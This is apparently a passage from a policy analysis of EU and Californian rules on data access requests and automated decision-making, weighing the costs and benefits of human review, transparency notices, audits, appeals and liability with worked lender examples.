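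The court ruled in March 2026 that a company may refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made it to create artificial grounds for compensation, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. Judges can consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon afterwards they made the request and how they behaved, including any similar claims against other companies. Drivers do well on this test, since they have to give Uber their data to work and want to know how it affects their pay. The judgment came four months after the Commission's proposal and weakens the case for changing the law, because it shows that existing law already protects the optician.

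National governments have narrowed the proposal. The draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026) replaces the test of purpose with a requirement that the company demonstrate the requester's "abusive intention", and appears to drop the limit on broad requests. Its examples of abuse include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and provoking an infringement to claim compensation.

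One new example in the recital, requests made with the "intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", could still cause trouble for drivers. A company in a lawsuit could use it against a driver who asks for the data that would prove her case, though governments may have meant it for people who flood an opponent with requests to delay a trial. EDRi would prefer to leave the article unchanged. If it does change, EDRi wants it to state that people need not justify a request, and that a request isn't abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. A further sentence protecting requests for evidence in a genuine dispute would remove most of the risk to drivers while still letting companies refuse requests like the one Brillen Rottler described.

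## What the two rules cost

A company has to pay someone to answer an access request, write a notice or check a refusal. Critics of the two rules argue that much of this money is wasted because review and disclosure prevent little harm. They also argue that this work takes time and delays or prevents the benefits of automation.

Both rules cost money, but in different ways. Transparency notices are mostly a fixed cost. If a lender spends €20,000 on a notice and a web page for requesting explanations, the cost per applicant is 20 cents with 100,000 applicants and €40 with 500. Human review costs about the same per decision, however many decisions there are. Transparency is therefore hardest on small organisations, and oversight is hardest on those that make many low-value decisions. A mobile operator that pays €6 to have someone check each application for a €10-a-month contract spends more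 than half of the first month's revenue on the check.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a lender's software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 4% of them wrong. Each error costs somebody €400. A review costs €6, or about ten minutes of an employee's time, and reviewers catch half of the errors in the decisions they check.

Reviewing every decision prevents €800,000 of harm and costs €600,000, a gain of €200,000. But if reviewers also wrongly overturn 1% of the 96,000 correct decisions, at €400 each, the lender loses money overall. It does much better if it can identify the riskiest 20,000 decisions, which contain 60% of the errors, and review only those.

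| What the lender reviews | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Harm from wrong overturns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no wrong overturns | €800,000 | €600,000 | €0 | +€200,000 |
| Everything, with 1% wrong overturns | €800,000 | €600,000 | €384,000 | −€184,000 |
| The riskiest 20,000 | €480,000 | €120,000 | €70,400 | +€289,600 |
| The other 80,000 | €320,000 | €480,000 | €313,600 | −€473,600 |

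Among the riskiest decisions 12% are wrong, compared with 2% of the others. If *p* is the chance that a decision is wrong, reviewing it is worthwhile when

*p* × 0.5 × €400 > €6 + (1 − *p*) × 0.01 × €400

This is true when *p* is above about 4.9%. The assumption that reviewers catch half the errors is a guess, since measured rates vary widely. But reviewing the riskiest group is still worthwhile if they catch only a fifth, whereas reviewing every decision is worthwhile only if they catch more than about 62%. The claim that review prevents too little harm is therefore a convincing argument against checking every decision, but a weak one against checking just the riskiest.

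The same calculation can include delay. If review holds up every decision for two days, and applicants would pay €2 a day to avoid waiting, the delay costs €400,000, which would eliminate the gain even if reviewers never overturned a correct decision. If only the riskiest 20,000 applicants wait, the delay costs €80,000 and review still gains €209,600. The lender could reduce the delay further by releasing approvals at once and holding back only refusals.

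### What the calculation leaves out

The €400 is an average, and a wrong refusal usually does far more harm to someone who needs a mortgage than to someone who wants a holiday loan. A lender should take that into account when it picks cases for review.

Other harms, such as discrimination or the insult of being judged by a machine, have no obvious price. Reviewing the riskiest 20,000 decisions leaves 1,600 errors among the other 80,000. If most of those errors fall on recent immigrants, the outcome is much less fair than if they fell at random, even though the total is the same. This could easily happen if the lender uses the model's confidence to find risky cases, because the model may assign high confidence to wrong decisions about people it has little data on.

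The calculation also leaves out who bears the costs. The lender pays for the reviews, but the applicants bear much of the harm from errors. Suppose the lender bears only €100 of each €400 loss. Reviewing the riskiest group would save it €120,000 in errors, but wages would cancel out that saving and wrong overturns would cost it another €17,600. The lender would therefore be €17,600 worse off, even though the reviews would make everyone together €289,600 better off. This is a good reason to have a legal rule, since a lender that looks only at its own accounts would not review anything.

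Nor does the calculation count harm to people like Maya's sister, about whom nobody made a decision.

### California's estimates

In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that a package of draft rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. Annual cybersecurity audits accounted for about $2 billion of this, and the rules on automated decisions for $835 million.

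The $835 million depends on two rough assumptions. The agency assumed that each business would need four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days, at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. It did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would be affected, so it calculated the cost for a quarter, half and all of them and took the average. The estimate mostly covers the cost of informing people and letting them opt out, and has no separate item for the wages of people who hear appeals.

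The agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, which reduced the first-year cost of the whole package to about $1.2 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports a saving of 83% for the rules on automated decisions alone.

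That saving seems to come entirely from covering fewer businesses. In its final statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency expects the rules to apply to 10% of businesses, or 5,233, down from an average of about 58% across its earlier scenarios. Multiplying 5,233 by the midpoint of the old cost per business gives $143 million, which is 83% less than $835 million. A business that still has to comply should therefore expect to pay about as much as before.

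The agency's estimate of the whole package's ten-year cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, partly because the agency began to assume that businesses already follow a cybersecurity framework. The rules on automated decisions account for $448 million (9%) of the lower estimate, or about $8,600 a year for each business covered. To justify that cost, a business would have to prevent about 20 errors a year that each cost someone $430. A large lender could probably do this easily, but a firm that makes 50 decisions a year could not.

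The agency puts the benefits of the package at $282 billion over ten years. All of these benefits come from businesses losing less to cybercrime because of the audits and risk assessments, and none from the rules on automated decisions. The figure is also hard to believe, because the benefits reach $111 billion in 2037 alone, about 50 times the $2.2 billion in cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded for California in 2023. Many victims never report their losses, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

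In an August 2024 form, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) said it could not find information to reliably quantify the benefits to consumers, including less discrimination. Its figures therefore can't show whether notices and opt-outs are worth their cost.

### The Commission's €5 billion

The European Commission's *Digital Package* Q&A page predicts that simpler rules on data, AI and cybersecurity will save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. But the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found estimates of up to €6.055 billion by 2029 in the supporting documents, and the Commission's simplification page gives €1.2 billion a year.

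Little of this money seems to come from the two rules. The Commission expects simpler cookie rules to save over €800 million a year, and it expects a one-time saving of about €1.5 billion from exemptions to the rules on switching cloud providers. Most of the cloud saving assumes that companies will avoid renegotiating 100,000 contracts at about €10,160 each. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) concedes that it is "not possible to support these claims with precise figures" for the changes to the GDPR, which include the exemption from notices and the looser test for automated decisions.

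The Commission reports that some companies told it they had held back from automating decisions because a human could also have made them. This is a plausible, concrete example of the claim about forfeited benefits. But the Commission doesn't estimate how many companies held back or what they would have saved, or put a value on the errors a human might have caught.

The Commission also prepared no full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, rejects this argument because it considers the consequences far-reaching. EDRi's *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) adds that the Commission lacked credible evidence that reopening the laws would improve legal certainty. Both have a point. If the Commission couldn't estimate the savings, it had more reason to examine the possible harm before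 proposing the changes.

When the British government introduced the bill that became its 2025 Act, it predicted a benefit to the economy of about £10 billion over ten years. The bill also covered digital identity, data sharing between companies and a map of underground pipes and cables, so the total doesn't measure the value of more automated decisions.

### What business critics argue

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) is most persuasive when it objects to overly broad rules. CalChamber (2025) gives the example of software that flags missing parts of a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for them. The software makes no decision and the applicant gets a quicker answer, so a notice and an opt-out would add cost without protecting anyone. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that other commenters feared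 the draft definition could cover spreadsheets and calculators. The agency accepted much of this criticism when it narrowed the definition.

In a paper on CalChamber's website, Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024) called the agency's first estimate seriously understated, partly because the agency counted too few businesses and ignored how consumers and businesses would respond to the rules. Those responses could change the cost a great deal. If 5% of a lender's 100,000 applicants opted out, and deciding their cases by hand cost €30 more each, the lender would pay an extra €150,000 a year. It could avoid this by offering an appeal instead, but then it would have to pay for the appeals.

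The estimated number of businesses may have been too high, but this is harder to determine. The agency later expected the rules to cover only a tenth of those businesses, although it had also narrowed the rules by then.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* predicts 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028 but 358,000 more in 2037. After the board adopted the final rules, CalChamber complained of this "paper-thin economic analysis" and the tens of thousands of job losses it predicted. Both job predictions cover the whole package, in which the cybersecurity audits cost far more than the rules on automated decisions, so they are weak evidence against notices or human review.

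Some of the cost will reach customers. California's association of estate agents argued, in comments published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, that consumers would inevitably bear the cost of audits and risk assessments. They would probably bear the cost of review too. If the lender in the example passed on the full cost, each applicant would pay €6 for reviewing all decisions, or €1.20 for reviewing only the riskiest. Applicants would not have been consulted, though many might accept €1.20 as insurance against a wrong refusal.

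The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research organisation that is often critical of regulation, worries more about uncertainty. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objects that the Council moved the clarification about contracts into a recital and left the EDPB, the board of EU regulators, to specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. A company that can't tell whether it may automate has to pay for reviewers it may not need or give up the automation. It may also be unable to challenge the board's guidance directly, since an EU court dismissed Meta's case against one of the board's opinions because the opinion was not legally binding. (Meta has appealed.)

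Official estimates miss this cost. A company can still contest a regulator's decision against it, as Uber is doing, but only after years of not knowing whether its system is legal. A fixed list of significant decisions, like California's, or a published minimum standard for review would reduce that uncertainty without necessarily loosening the rules.

Privacy groups had preferred California's broader draft, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) had commended the agency for it. Their best argument is that official estimates include what businesses spend but not what people lose. A narrower rule therefore always looks cheaper, even if it mainly moves the cost of errors from businesses to the people they make decisions about.

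### Audits, appeals and liability

California's agency compared its rules only with narrower and wider versions of them. But other measures might prevent the same harm for less money.

An audit can correct an error for everyone at once. Suppose an auditor finds that the lender's model misreads payslips from one large employer, which causes 1,000 of the 4,000 errors. If the audit and repair cost €50,000, they prevent €400,000 of harm in the first year, a better return than reviewing even the riskiest decisions. An audit is much less useful for unusual cases, such as an applicant who missed a payment while in hospital. Audit requirements also need enforcement, since New York City's experience suggests that many employers will publish nothing if the authorities rarely check.

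Appeals concentrate reviewers' time on people who think something went wrong. Suppose 30% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 3,000 people whose decisions were right. Suppose also that each appeal costs €30 because the reviewer reads new evidence. This evidence helps her correct 80% of the errors, but she wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. The appeals then gain €246,000, nearly as much as reviewing the riskiest 20,000 decisions, and they don't delay anyone else.

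The result is much worse if few people appeal. If only 5% of those with wrong decisions appeal (the rate Cigna expected among its patients), along with 500 others, the gain falls to €41,000 and 3,840 of the 4,000 errors remain. A company that saves money on notices and explanations may therefore lose most of the benefit of its appeals.

Liability would leave the choice of method to the company. If the lender had to pay €400 for each error, it would have good reason to find the cheapest mix of audits, reviews and better software, and it would know far more about its own costs than a regulator. The GDPR already gives people a right to compensation for damage, but people who lose €400 will rarely sue, and they may not be able to prove what the software did. If one victim in ten recovers the money, each error costs the lender €40 on average, and reviewing even the riskiest decisions would cost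 it more than it saves.

Courts could correct for this by awarding ten times the loss, but that would encourage people to manufacture claims, as Brillen Rottler accused its newsletter subscriber of doing. A regulator's fine avoids that problem because the money doesn't go to the person who complains. But fines and compensation both come too late for harms that money can't repair, so they are a poor substitute for a check before a decision that could take away someone's home.

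### What a company gains from a nominal reviewer

A company can also save money by pretending to review decisions, since rules like California's don't cover decisions with enough human involvement. Wilson Sonsini reports that when the California agency's board met in May 2025, members of the public worried that employers would certify themselves out of the rules.

An employee who spends ten seconds on each of the lender's 100,000 decisions works for about 278 hours. At the same wage as before, that costs €10,000 instead of €600,000. She would catch almost nothing, and her work would hardly count as meaningful review. But a regulator would have to find out how she works before it could fine the lender. If the lender thought it had a 5% chance of being caught, honest review of every decision would be cheaper only if the fine were above €11.8 million.

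Companies are less tempted to use a nominal human reviewer where they have a cheap and honest alternative. The agency estimates that a Californian business can admit that software makes its decisions and comply with the rules for about $8,600 a year, plus the cost of any appeals. It would gain little more than that saving from a nominal reviewer, unless it also wants to keep applicants from learning about the software. In the EU, a company that has no exception under Article 22 can't lawfully leave the decision to software, so it has far more to gain from a nominal reviewer.

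This is probably the best economic argument for the Commission's looser reading of the contract exception. A lender that is allowed to automate decisions openly has less reason to pretend that a person made them. Its applicants also gain a right to human intervention, which they would not have if the lender successfully passed off the decision as human. But the lender would also lose a reason to employ real reviewers, so the change would help applicants only if most existing review is token.

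Regulators could make sham human review less profitable by asking for time records, which would require no change in the law. A lender would struggle to explain how one employee meaningfully considered 100,000 applications in seven working weeks.
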